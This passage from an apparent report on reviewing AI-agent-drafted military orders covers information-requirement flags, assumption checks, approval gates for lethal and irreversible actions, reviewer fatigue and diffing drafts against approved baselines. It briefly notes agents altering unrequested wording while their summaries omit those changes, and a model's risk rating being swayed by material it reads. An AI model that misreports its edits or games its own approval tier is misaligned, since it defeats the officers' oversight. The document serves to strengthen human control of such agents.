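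Bolton and Prescott worry more about requirements that serve no decision, which they say staffs often produce. The two complaints are compatible, because an assessment can inform a decision whose date nobody can predict. But reviewers need to know which decision a claim bears on, or they can't tell whether an error in it would matter. A staff that broadens its list should write down which choice each assessment could change, such as moving the main effort or withdrawing a force.

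Even a good list goes out of date. *Critical Information for Informed Decision Making* (Salerno, 2025) gives an example from Warfighter 25-01, a large command-post exercise. The 1st Armored Division had planned to win by moving its armoured brigades quickly, but a difficult river crossing slowed it down, and the enemy used the time to set up long-range artillery and air defences. The division switched to a slower approach in which its artillery attacked the air defences so that its helicopters could destroy the enemy's guns. It didn't revise its FFIRs until a review halfway through the exercise. Salerno, an officer on the division's staff, says this delay left a blind spot in planning and execution.

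The new FFIRs gave priority to problems that would affect the artillery and aviation brigades. If the division had been using the old list to flag claims, reviewers would have kept checking what the armoured brigades needed for speed after the plan had come to depend on artillery and aviation. Salerno adds that continual revision would have shown how important forward refuelling points had become. A claim about one of those points could have gone from minor to critical even though its wording stayed the same. The staff therefore needs to trace the flags again whenever the commander changes the approach, including in annexes that the agents haven't rewritten. Joint Staff J7 likewise advises headquarters to review CCIRs periodically as the mission and conditions change.

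Some staffs never get a useful list. The U.S. Army's *Staff Facilitation of Commander Decision-Making in LSCO* (2023) reports that, across several warfighter exercises, staff processes often failed to meet the information requirements behind commanders' decisions. Small Wars Journal (2025) lists likely causes of poor running estimates, including commanders who can't or won't say what information they need and junior staff who don't know the context of the operation. These are observers' judgements from exercises and include no failure rates, but they point to a serious problem for flagging. A poor list gives reviewers the wrong claims to check, and the resulting flags can look as orderly as those made from a good list.

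The oldest of these criticisms comes from operations where the commander could hardly predict his decisions. In *CCIR for Complex and Uncertain Environments*, Spinuzzi (2007) describes how Colonel Gregory Fontenot took a US brigade to Bosnia in December 1995 to enforce a peace agreement. Fontenot began with PIRs linked to the decisions he expected to make, but soon abandoned them because he couldn't foresee specific decisions or know when answers would arrive, and technical sensors couldn't answer many of his questions. He began asking about demographics, economics and how effective his own brigade was. He said that a commander faces few major decisions in a conventional battle, but that in Bosnia he made important ones every day.

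Spinuzzi concludes that CCIRs are still useful in such conditions if they focus on assessing progress. He objects to only one of their four purposes in doctrine, limiting the information that reaches the commander. Drawing on research into expert decision-makers, he argues that commanders recognise trends by working with raw information, and a short list can hide a pattern that nobody thought to ask about. Flagging limits information in a similar way, because it uses the list to filter what reviewers check. It is less restrictive, since the commander can still read the whole plan and reviewers still sample the unflagged claims, but sampling single claims is a poor way to notice a pattern spread across twenty of them. A staff reviewing a counter-insurgency plan therefore has good reason to spend a smaller share of its hours on claims flagged for the commander's decisions.

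### A list the drafting agent did not write

Despite these faults, a short list approved by the commander can expose mistakes that any ranking by the drafting agent might repeat, because the list comes from someone else. An agent that misunderstands the operation may leave an important point out of the draft and then rate the surrounding claims as unimportant. The commander's list matters more as agents gain freedom to find their own information. According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), an agent that seeks out information acquires decision rights, because its choice of sources determines what the commander has to reason with.

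The commander's signature doesn't guarantee this independence. In the staff college experiment described in *Enhancing Mission Analysis*, the intelligence agent drafted a list of intelligence gaps and a table of collection requirements, which are used to develop PIRs. A commander who approves PIRs developed this way may be approving the agent's priorities. As a safeguard, the commander and staff can list the decisions before they open the draft. Bolton and Prescott suggest that headquarters keep a running list, approved by senior leaders, of common decision points such as committing a reserve or changing the main effort. This list would exist before any agent started work on the plan.

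Software that tracks CCIRs checks reports from the field rather than the draft plan. The *Maven Smart System (MSS) Specialist Course Manual* (2026), a draft labeled "unofficial" that carries the name of US Army Europe and Africa (USAREUR-AF), describes alerts on a platform that combines data for headquarters. Staff sections load thresholds for fuel, personnel and other requirements, and the system alerts them when reported data cross one. The manual tells users to treat an alert as a prompt to investigate. The alerts do not test whether the threshold or anything else in a draft order is right. If an agent has written the wrong fuel level into the plan and the staff loads it, the alert will come too early or too late. Thresholds are therefore among the claims that reviewers should flag.

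A Chinese system goes further and produces the requirements itself. A team led by Bo Huang of the National University of Defence Technology described it in a March 2026 paper, according to CW Pakistan. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială militară a Chinei i-a depășit pe comandanții umani* recounts a simulated amphibious assault in which the researchers compared the system with five officers who averaged 12 years of service. The system detected that it had no information on the enemy's reserves and recommended sending reconnaissance units to find them. La República's *China prueba una IA militar que toma decisiones en combate más rápido* (2026) reports that the system assigned the units itself, which would give it considerably more authority.

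Both outlets report that the system sped up the decision cycle by 43 per cent and recalled key data with more than 90 per cent accuracy when communications failed. These figures don't show how often the system chose the right requirements, and neither account describes testing it on draft plans. The researchers acknowledge that the system depends on past data and has trouble with commanders who have no record of earlier decisions.

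Still, an agent can help by finding gaps that a tired staff could overlook, such as the missing reserves. A headquarters could have a separate agent propose requirements after the commander has set the list, and then discuss the differences. If the agent's list came first, the commander might just approve it, and the flags would no longer be independent of the machines that wrote the plan.

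## Flagging the assumptions a plan rests on

The commander's list covers known open questions. A plan also rests on many unstated assumptions, which reviewers can miss even if they check every written claim. In the river-crossing plan, a reviewer could confirm the route, the bridge's capacity and the reserve's 90-minute march, but those checks would be useless if the enemy destroyed the bridge the night before. Many correct claims can depend on one assumption, so the staff needs a way to find the assumptions and decide which ones to review.

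### The key assumptions check

Intelligence analysts use an exercise called the key assumptions check, which lists what a judgement takes for granted and tests each item. It is one of the structured analytic techniques, which are step-by-step methods for laying out reasoning so that other people can challenge it. CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, a manual of these techniques, offers them as a help with incomplete information and the limits of the human mind. The check has four steps:

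1. Write down the current judgement where everyone can see it.
2. List every premise, stated or unstated, that must be true for the judgement to hold.
3. Challenge each premise by asking why it must be true and whether it would hold under all conditions.
4. Cut the list to the premises the judgement can't do without, and note what events or information would undo each one.

The judgement in a military plan is usually that the chosen course of action will work. Analysts challenging a premise behind that judgement ask how confident they are in the premise, why, and whether it has become less true over time. The last question is useful for agent-drafted plans, because an agent working from last week's order may carry over a premise that is no longer true.

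IrregularChat Wiki's *Key Assumptions Check* describes a version, credited to Beebe and Pherson, in which a group that includes outsiders also labels each assumption supported, uncertain or unsupported. A photograph of the bridge taken this morning would support the assumption that it is standing. If the only evidence were a month-old report, the assumption would be uncertain, and with no evidence it would be unsupported.

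*Managing Assumptions in Planning and Execution* (Marshall, 2011) quotes joint military doctrine that separates facts, such as the verified positions of forces, from assumptions, which are suppositions. Planners should keep an assumption only if it is both valid (likely to be true) and necessary (planning can't continue without it). The assumption that the enemy will leave the far bank undefended isn't valid if scouts have seen trenches there.

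The validity test determines which assumptions a staff may make, but an assumption that passes can still need review. An assumption may count as valid even with a 1 in 5 chance of being false. Evidence also goes out of date. A photograph taken this morning can show that a bridge was standing then, but not that it will be standing tomorrow night, when the brigade needs it.

### Load-bearing and vulnerable assumptions

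Assumption-Based Planning, a method developed at the research organisation RAND, deals more directly with the risk of failure. Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* sets out five steps in which planners identify a plan's assumptions, pick out those that are both load-bearing and vulnerable, and use signposts, shaping actions and hedging actions to prepare for problems.

An assumption is load-bearing if the plan would have to change significantly without it. The Lateral Lens' *Assumption-Based Planning* describes the test as supposing the assumption is false and seeing whether the plan changes. An assumption is vulnerable if a plausible event could break it within the plan's life. Dewar treats these as separate tests and then ranks the assumptions that meet both.

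Under the two tests, reviewers flag an assumption if it is load-bearing and could plausibly fail before the operation ends. The table applies this rule to four invented assumptions in the river-crossing plan, which now covers three days.

| Assumption | Load-bearing? | Vulnerable within three days? | Flag? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The northern bridge will be standing when the brigade arrives. | Yes: the whole brigade crosses there | Yes: enemy artillery can reach it | Yes |
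| An ally will let supply trucks keep using its roads. | Yes: there is no other supply route | No: the agreement has months to run | No |
| Town officials will be reachable by mobile phone. | No: liaison teams can drive to them | Yes: the network may fail | No |
| The battalion in the forest is the only enemy force that can reach the bridgehead. | Yes: the scouts watch only the forest road | Yes: another force may be on its way | Yes |

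The assumption about the ally's roads is more likely to fail the longer the plan runs. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each day that the ally withdraws permission, the chance of losing the roads is 0.3 per cent over three days and about 9 per cent over ninety. The assumption might therefore need a flag in a theatre campaign plan but not in a brigade's order.

The rule also limits the number of flags. Mind Tools, a management training site, gives a plan's specific date as an example of an assumption that could be very vulnerable, and an operation order contains many specific times. Most of these times can slip without changing the plan, so they aren't load-bearing and don't need this flag.

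A yes-or-no test is cruder than multiplying the chance of error by the consequence weight, and it can miss an unlikely disaster, such as the loss of the only supply route. *ATP 2-33.4* (2020), the US Army's manual on intelligence analysis, describes a technique for such cases called high-impact/low-probability analysis. Analysts work out how the unlikely event could happen and which signs would give early warning. A staff could do this for the one or two load-bearing assumptions whose failure would be worst, even when it considers them safe.

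Reviewers can use the last three steps of Dewar's method to check whether the plan is ready for the loss of the bridge, even though they can't verify tonight that it will be standing tomorrow. A signpost is a warning sign that the assumption may be failing, such as enemy drones circling the bridge. A shaping action helps keep the assumption true, such as moving air defences to the bridge. A hedging action prepares for the assumption to fail, such as keeping floating bridge sections nearby. A draft that contains none of these needs fixing, whether or not the bridge survives. The signpost may also belong among the CCIRs.

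Assumption-based planning (ABP) suits the review of a finished draft. Dewar (2009), in *Beyond ABP as a post-planning tool*, describes it as having the relatively narrow role of testing and improving existing plans. The key assumptions check is most useful at the start of a project, though analysts can repeat it before settling their conclusions. A staff can therefore give the agents a checked list of assumptions to plan from, and later check the draft for new ones.

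### Evidence that the check works

There is little evidence on whether structured techniques for checking assumptions improve analysis. In 2016, Artner, Girven and Bruce reported in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* that US intelligence agencies had greatly increased their use of structured techniques but weren't routinely measuring the effect on analysis. For a pilot study, they interviewed managers and methodologists, held a focus group with analysts, and read 63 documents from the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Intelligence Council. Eighteen of the documents used or mentioned at least one structured technique. Scenarios were the most common, and only one document, a CIA assessment, was built around an assumptions check.

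That assessment identified four assumptions behind a widely shared judgement. For each one, the analysts weighed the evidence on both sides, noted gaps, considered what would follow if it was wrong, and looked for signs that it had stopped being true. An appendix recorded their confidence in each assumption, any dissent, and how critical it was to the conclusions. These ratings closely resemble Dewar's two tests.

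Artner and colleagues judged that documents that used structured techniques covered a broader range of outcomes than the others. They also found the line between assumptions and judgements particularly clear where analysts had used an assumptions check. But they did not examine accuracy, and they said their sample was too small for general conclusions. The reviewers who scored the documents also knew which ones used the techniques, and analysts who choose a structured method may differ from their colleagues in skill or available time. The study provides one good example of an assumptions check but does not measure how often the technique catches a false assumption.

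The experiments they cite tested other techniques, with mixed results. Structured hypothesis testing markedly improved accuracy in one experiment with military analysts but had little effect in another. A third experiment tested analysis of competing hypotheses, in which analysts look for evidence against each possible explanation. The technique reduced confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, but only in people without an intelligence background.

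Research on devil's advocates, who are assigned to argue against the accepted view, is more relevant here because they often challenge assumptions. According to Artner and colleagues, studies found that the role doesn't necessarily make people re-examine their assumptions and sometimes increases confidence in the preferred answer. The Army's manual warns that the exercise can become an argument in which analysts take sides. A reviewer who really doubts that the bridge will survive may therefore be more useful than one assigned to argue that it won't.

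In *Restructuring structured analytic techniques in intelligence*, Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) make the more basic objection that a technique designed to reduce one bias can push people into the opposite one, so that overconfident analysts become underconfident. A staff that learns to doubt every assumption might prepare for so many failures that it has too few troops left for the crossing. They also suspect that breaking a judgement into many small ones makes the result less consistent, because each small judgement adds its own error. Their argument is theoretical and concerns structured techniques in general, but a headquarters can easily check for the second problem by having two officers rate the same assumptions separately. If the officers often disagree about which assumptions are load-bearing, the flags depend heavily on who did the rating.

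Finding a weak assumption also doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. A former member of US Central Command's red team, which challenges the headquarters' own plans, wrote in War on the Rocks that the command's 2013 plans for Afghanistan and Syria rested on two core assumptions, one of them about the Afghan security forces. The writer says that commanders and planners struggled with uncomfortable analysis even when they recognised it was valid, and that planners with tight deadlines tend towards whatever seems most plausible and least contentious. A fluent draft from an agent is likely to seem both plausible and uncontentious.

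### Premises that the agent leaves out

Agents already list assumptions, as the "overall" agent did in the staff college experiment, but listing them is only the second step of the check. Artner and colleagues found that many National Intelligence Council documents opened with key assumptions and then offered no alternative hypotheses. An agent's draft can have the same fault, and its list will also omit any premise the agent never stated.

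In the river-crossing plan, the intelligence annex describes only one enemy battalion, which is in the forest. The agent assumes there are no others but doesn't state this in the draft. Reviewers who check claims against sources will find nothing wrong, so someone has to write the assumption down before anyone can flag it.

Human planners also leave assumptions unstated. RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) traces many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that an organisation's leaders didn't anticipate or had "forgotten" they were making. But if a colleague asks a human planner why the scouts watch only one road, the planner may remember the reason. A drafting agent asked the same question will generate a new answer, which may be a plausible justification that had no part in producing the plan.

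The wording of a draft can reveal some hidden assumptions. A higher headquarters may assume that the northern bridge will be available, and an agent summarising its order may write "the brigade will cross by the northern bridge" as if this were settled. A reviewer can find such sentences quickly by searching the draft for "will" and "must", then check whether each one is an order, a verified fact or an assumption. The search won't find the missing second battalion, because the draft doesn't mention it.

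A second model can look for gaps like this one. It should work from the mission and the source documents before it receives the draft, since a model that starts from the draft may accept the draft's account of the enemy. Even then, it may miss the same things the drafting agent missed.

Officers who haven't seen the draft are the best protection against shared blind spots. For the same reason, Beebe and Pherson's version uses outsiders, and the Army's devil's advocates usually take no part in the original deliberations. An officer who has fought in similar country might ask what else could come down the other roads. But people who haven't read the plan can list only what any plan for the mission would need. They won't know that this one relies on a single bridge, so they should write their list first, then read the plan and add to it.

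Comparing two lists gives a rough estimate of how many assumptions both have missed. Suppose the officers list 12 load-bearing assumptions and the second model lists 10, with 6 in common. The officers found 6 of the model's 10, or 60 per cent. If their 12 are also 60 per cent of all the load-bearing assumptions, there are 20 in total. The two lists together contain 16, so about 4 are on neither. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations.

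The estimate is reliable only if the lists are independent. If the drafting agent lists 12 assumptions and the second model lists 10, with 9 in common, the same calculation gives a total of about 13. The two lists already contain 13 different assumptions, so they appear complete. But the models may agree because they were trained on similar material and miss the same assumptions. Even when people write the lists, obvious assumptions tend to appear on every list, which makes the estimate too low.

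Checking assumptions has to fit into the ten hours set aside for flagged claims, of which the eight decisions in the earlier example could take 4.8. Guidance on the key assumptions check allows an hour or two. A one-hour session with all five officers would use 5 of the remaining 5.2 hours, leaving almost no time for lethal actions or departures from the baseline. With two officers, the same session would use 2 reviewer-hours. Another option is a premortem, a technique developed by the psychologist Gary Klein. Participants imagine that the plan has failed, write down possible reasons on their own, and then combine their lists. This takes at most half an hour, or 2.5 reviewer-hours for all five officers, and it draws out premises that nobody would think to call assumptions.

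A headquarters can test each kind of list on old exercise plans in which a known assumption failed. The 1st Armored Division's plan for Warfighter 25-01, for instance, depended on moving quickly, and a difficult river crossing slowed the division down. The testers would give the original plan to an agent, a second model and a few officers who don't know the outcome, and record which of them list the assumption that failed. They should use plans with no published account, since a published account may be in a model's training data. They should also count the assumptions in each list, because a list of 200 will probably include the right one but would take 20 hours to review at six minutes each.

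## Approval gates for irreversible and lethal actions

Checking assumptions can't guarantee that the bridge will stand or that the battalion in the forest is the only one nearby, so some errors will remain in the plan when the brigade starts to carry it out. An approval gate holds an action until a named person approves it, which gives the headquarters one more chance to catch these errors.

### Sorting actions by harm and reversibility

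Whether an action needs an approval gate depends on how much harm it would do if it were wrong and whether the headquarters could undo it in time. If an agent deletes the only copy of a distribution list, the loss is permanent but trivial. Sending a battalion down the wrong road is a serious mistake, but the headquarters can turn it round by radio if someone notices early enough.

Many actions are less reversible than they look. A column that drives back to where it started has still burned fuel and may have been seen by an enemy drone. Waiting can also be irreversible. If the reserve leaves too late to reach the bridgehead before the enemy, no later order will make up for the delay, so an approval gate that holds up the reserve can do as much harm as a wrong order.

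The gate belongs before the first step that the headquarters can't undo, which may come well before the harm itself. Nobody can stop a shell once the gun has fired, even though the damage comes when it lands. If the crew fires as soon as the message arrives, the headquarters has to decide before it sends the message. Putting the gate much earlier, however, means approving the strike on older information. If an officer approves a strike at noon for 0400 the next morning, the information about the target will be sixteen hours old when the shells land.

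### When a drafted order becomes an action

A drafted order becomes an action in three steps: the commander or an authorised officer releases it, the headquarters transmits it, and a subordinate acts on it. Any of these steps can be the irreversible one.

Release is normally reversible because the order is still inside the headquarters. That changes if software sends every order as soon as it is signed. After transmission, a cancellation works only if it arrives before the unit acts. Suppose the crossing order goes to eight units, and each has a 95 per cent chance of receiving and understanding a cancellation in time. If those chances are independent, there is only a 66 per cent chance that all eight will stop. The staff should treat such an order as irreversible once it is transmitted.

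The timing of the approval gate also depends on who or what receives the order. A battalion commander may query an order that looks wrong, but a drone that accepts missions directly from the network will start at once. An order to the drone therefore needs a gate before transmission, while the same order to a gun crew can wait for a later gate if the crew needs a further command to fire.

Preliminary orders need the same scrutiny. If a warning order lets engineers destroy a bridge at their own discretion, a gate on the main order would come too late. A warning order that only tells them to prepare the bridge for demolition leaves the decision open. Armies already use the term "on order" for tasks that wait for a later command. With this wording, the headquarters can send the whole plan early and put gates only on the few tasks that need them.

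### Collateral damage estimation

US forces already put more work into approving strikes that they expect to do more harm. Analysts use collateral damage estimation to predict the harm that an attack on a military target would do to nearby civilians and civilian property. The publicly known versions of the US method have five levels. At the first, analysts confirm the target and look for civilian or protected buildings within reach of the weapon's effects. If they find none, the analysis can stop. Otherwise they go on to levels that take more work, where they consider the choice of weapon, its fuze, the direction of attack and the construction of the surrounding buildings. At the fifth level, they estimate how many civilians the strike would kill or wound.

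Strikes with higher casualty estimates need more senior approval. A field commander may approve a strike with low expected harm, but one whose estimated casualties exceed the limit for the operation goes to a more senior commander or to civilian leaders. A target in a crowded street therefore gets more analysis and a more senior decision than one in open country, which takes little time to review.

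This arrangement depends on accurate inputs. If the plan puts a hospital 500 metres from its true position, the analysts may find no protected building at the first level, and the strike will go to a junior approver with hardly any analysis. Reviewers therefore need to check the hospital's location before anyone makes the estimate. The method also covers only one kind of harm, so a strike on a bridge in empty country gets a low estimate even if the brigade needs that bridge the next morning.

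The doctrine around these estimates changed in April 2026, when the military approved a revision of joint targeting doctrine without announcing it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. The revision adds material on reducing civilian harm, which appeared weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab. It also adds a chapter on future targeting, including "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The latest public edition dates from 2018, so outsiders can't check whether the revision changed how damage estimates govern approval.

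### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 places a gate much earlier, before a weapon enters service. The Pentagon issued it in November 2012 and last revised it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before its development and deployment unless it meets a specific exemption, as Army Recognition's *US DoD updates autonomy in weapons system directive* explains. The directive also requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

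The US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapon systems doesn't require a person to approve each strike. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, notes that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the department's policy. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that the revision left the core of the directive unchanged. Breaking Defense reported that the revision added a flowchart of go/no-go decisions and a working group to oversee the process, but no major new limits.

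The directive fits planning agents poorly because it covers systems that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An agent that drafts a target list for officers to approve doesn't meet that definition. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the directive should explicitly include software that selects targets and commands weapons, because people still read the definition as referring to the drone or missile. It proposes covering any agent that can select and engage targets without an operator, and says this would include every military agent whose actions can lead to a kill. But the set of agents whose actions can lead to a kill is larger, because it includes those whose drafts lead to a strike only after an officer signs them. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues instead for tightening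 the existing definitions, which people routinely confuse with one another.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Secretary of War 90 days to issue an update and required annual reviews after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the department doesn't appear to have published one by early December.

Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). The bill would also bar the use of AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgement, although NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the text doesn't specify what that judgement would involve. The Senate panel's version is more specific about autonomous weapons.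 It would require ways for operators to intervene or shut a system down, and records of the data and logic behind target selection, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The measure was still a bill when the law firm Greenberg Traurig published its *Defense Readout* (2026) on 17 November.

International rules are further off. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that countries at a conference in Geneva in November gave themselves two more years to propose rules on autonomous weapons, and that those rules may be optional.

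Since 8 September, the Pentagon has required a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to software functions that are critical to safety or security, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A similar rule for orders would require a person to approve any AI-drafted line that assigns a target or removes a restriction on fire.

### Tiers for commercial agents

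Companies that sell agent software face the same sorting problem. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends three tiers in *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*. The military examples in the table are invented.

| Tier | Which actions | What happens | Example from the river crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Low-risk and reversible | The agent proceeds | Reformatting the supply annex |
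| Notify | Medium-risk | The agent proceeds and an operator knows about it | Moving a refuelling stop forward by an hour |
| Approve | High-risk or irreversible | The agent waits for a person | Firing on the battalion in the forest |

A second guide, AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, lets agents read data freely but requires one reviewer's approval for even a low-risk change. Payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval, sometimes from several people. There is no notify tier. The change to the refuelling stop, which would go ahead under the first scheme, would have to wait for a person's approval under this one. A headquarters that adopted the second scheme would catch more mistakes of this kind, but its officers would have many more requests to read.

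A notification protects only against actions that someone can still stop. The future systems in the Pentagon's new doctrine, in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it, resemble the notify tier. This can work for a truck convoy, which can be turned back, but a person monitoring a shell during a thirty-second flight cannot stop it. In response to NDTV's report, the Pentagon said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, which would put strikes in the approve tier.

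Both guides call for a time limit on each request, so that an absent reviewer doesn't stall the agent indefinitely. When the time runs out, the request goes to a second reviewer or the system applies a safe default, usually blocking the action. Blocking suits a strike, but it could be deadly if the action is an order to withdraw a company that is about to be surrounded. The staff therefore needs to decide in advance what the system will do at each gate if no reviewer responds.

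The second guide also advises against letting a language model alone decide an action's tier, because the material the model reads can influence its rating. A fixed rule, such as sending every fire order for approval, gives the same result however the agent words its request. The staff can let a model move actions into a stricter tier but never into a looser one.

### Disagreement about what is risky

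Fixed rules work for fire orders because everyone can recognise a fire order. Many other actions are harder to classify. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) assembled 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as installing a package or deploying software, and chose mostly difficult cases. He labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. He then had a language model label the same actions in the roles of a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict-compliance reviewer.

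Agreement among the three simulated reviewers was κ = 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Their majority view matched Turan's own label for 74 per cent of the actions. The reviewers weren't people and the cases were deliberately hard, so the κ value doesn't predict how often officers would disagree. The results do show how far tolerance for risk can change the length of a queue. On this set, the cautious reviewer labelled 45 actions safe and would stop the other 80, while the pragmatic one labelled 87 safe and would stop only 38.

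A headquarters can measure how much its officers disagree about which actions need human approval by having each of them sort the same fifty actions from an old exercise. The commander can then settle the rule for the actions they disagree on before the operation. Otherwise, whoever set up the software will determine which actions go to a person for approval.

Sorting actions one at a time can also miss reversible steps that together become irreversible. Suppose an agent lends the brigade's floating bridge sections to a neighbouring unit at 2000, sends the engineers who assemble them to another task at 2200, and gives their trucks to the supply column at midnight. The brigade could reverse any one of these steps in two hours. Reversing all three in sequence would take six hours, but the crossing is at 0400, only four hours after the last step. By midnight the brigade therefore has no backup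 if the northern bridge is destroyed, even though no single step looked important enough for an approval gate.

To catch this, the staff has to watch the state of the plan as well as each action. One way is to list the few things the operation can't do without, such as a spare means of crossing, and keep a running estimate of how long each would take to restore. Any step that pushes one of these estimates beyond the time remaining needs approval, however minor it looks. In the example, approval would be required at midnight, when restoring the bridge sections would take six hours and only four remained.

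### When approving becomes routine

AWS warns that sending every action to a person produces rubber-stamp approvals, which could limit how far extra review can make up for uncertain sorting. It says the same happens when reviewers must decide without the agent's reasoning, its sources or the likely consequences. It gives no figures for how often this happens.

An approval rate wouldn't show whether an officer reviews requests carefully. If 97 of 100 requests are sound, a careful officer approves 97 and an officer who reads nothing approves 100. The two rates are close, but the second officer has let through all three bad requests. To tell the officers apart, the headquarters needs to know how each one handled the bad requests.

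Turan models what fatigue could do. A guard, meaning software that scores each action for risk, lets the low scores through and escalates the rest to one reviewer. The reviewer's reliability after ℓ reviews is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, 60 per cent by the 45th, and 20 per cent from the 65th onwards. If the guard escalates too little, it lets dangerous actions through itself. If it escalates too much, the tired reviewer lets them through.

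| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Let through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25, escalating 64 per cent of actions lets through 42 per cent of the dangerous ones, compared with 57 per cent when the guard escalates everything. But Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measured it, and he says the result follows from that assumption. The failure rates are also high partly because the guard struggled with a difficult set of actions. A headquarters therefore shouldn't take 64 per cent as a target.

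The model has only one reviewer, who takes no breaks and does not see the worst actions first. By the same formula, five reviewers who took 25 actions each would miss nothing, and a lone reviewer who began with the 31 actions that Turan labelled for blocking would miss fewer than one of them on average. These results are too optimistic because, as Turan acknowledges, real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh. The results still suggest that rotating approvers and reserving their first hour for lethal actions could matter more than finding the perfect escalation rate.

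### Whether every lethal action needs a gate

One argument for gating every lethal action is that someone must answer for a killing, even if the error rate is low. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who wrote some of the defence bill's AI provisions, told NOTUS, "Lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm." The International Committee of the Red Cross goes further and wants a ban on using autonomous weapons against people, according to Mother Jones.

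There is also a practical reason to require approval for every strike, which doesn't depend on this moral claim. Estimates of rare catastrophes are unreliable, so if only the strikes with the highest risk scores require approval, one that needed review will sometimes go ahead without it. Requiring approval for all strikes removes the need for an estimate, and officers under pressure can't avoid review by lowering a score.

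One objection to approval gates is that they become a formality when approvers have no time to think. Suppose agents propose 30 strikes an hour, a proper decision takes ten minutes, and the headquarters has two approvers. Together they have 120 minutes an hour, or four minutes per strike. Each strike will still carry a signature, and the record will look the same as if the approvers had spent ten minutes on it. The signature may even do harm, because people later in the process assume that somebody checked. Critics made a similar complaint about Lavender, an Israeli system that listed suspected militants.

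Approvers need more than four minutes per strike, but that is a poor reason to remove the gate, because the same strikes would then get no review time. The headquarters could find three more approvers, take routine requests out of the queue, or limit itself to 12 strikes an hour. Commanders will resist the last option, since under the new targeting doctrine AI is expected to "increase the tempo of operations". But if a person is to judge every strike, the headquarters can't approve more strikes than people have time to judge.

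Delay also causes deaths, and an approver who blocks a sound request may leave a unit without support. In a September memo, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using counter-drone systems, and required a signed explanation for every refusal, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo concerns supplying equipment rather than strikes. If a headquarters applied the same explanation rule to strike approvals, refusing would take more work than approving, and a tired officer would have one more reason to approve. Asking for a one-line reason for either decision would avoid this.

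A universal approval gate is hardest to apply when an attack leaves only seconds to respond, as when missiles are approaching a ship. Nobody can approve each interception, so the captain has to approve them as a group by switching the defences on. AWS describes a commercial equivalent, in which a reviewer approves a pattern of actions once and later actions that match it go ahead. It advises keeping each approval narrow and revocable, and either excluding risky actions or requiring fresh confirmation for them at set intervals. Permission to shoot down incoming missiles for the next hour could meet those conditions, but permission to fire on any vehicle in the valley until further notice couldn't, because the approver wouldn't know which vehicles would come.

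## Flagging departures from earlier plans

After an officer approves one version of the river crossing on Monday, the agents may redraft the order several times by Tuesday. Nobody has time to reread all 600 claims in every draft, so departure flags show reviewers which claims differ from the baseline, the last version that someone with authority approved.

Armies already amend orders by issuing only the changes. The Department of Defense's dictionary of military terms defines a *fragmentary order* as an abbreviated operation order, usually issued day to day, that removes the need to restate the basic order. A battalion that receives a fragmentary order with a new crossing time can assume that the rest of the basic order still applies.

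That assumption is safe only if the fragmentary order includes every change. In a human staff, the officer who made the changes usually writes them down. An agent asked to change the time of one event may regenerate the whole paragraph and change other words too, and its summary may omit those changes. Reviewers therefore need a list of changes that comes from comparing the two texts.

### Comparing a draft with the order in force

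The comparison has four steps:

1. **Choose the baseline.** This is normally the signed operation order with all later fragmentary orders merged into it. The staff should take it from the signed copies, because an agent's working copy may already contain unapproved edits.
2. **Align the two texts.** Orders follow a standard sequence, so software can match paragraphs by heading and then match each sentence to its nearest equivalent. A claim without a match is an addition or a deletion.
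3. **Separate changes of wording from changes of meaning.** A change of meaning is one that could make a unit do something differently.
4. **Flag changes of meaning** in task, timing, boundary, authority or quantity, including those that come from additions and deletions.

The third step is the hardest to automate. A language model can sort hundreds of changes quickly, but it may label an important one as minor. The staff can limit this risk with a fixed rule: once software has converted measurements to the same units, any change to a number, time, place, unit name, task verb or word of permission is flagged, whatever the model's assessment.

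Here is an invented paragraph from the order in force:

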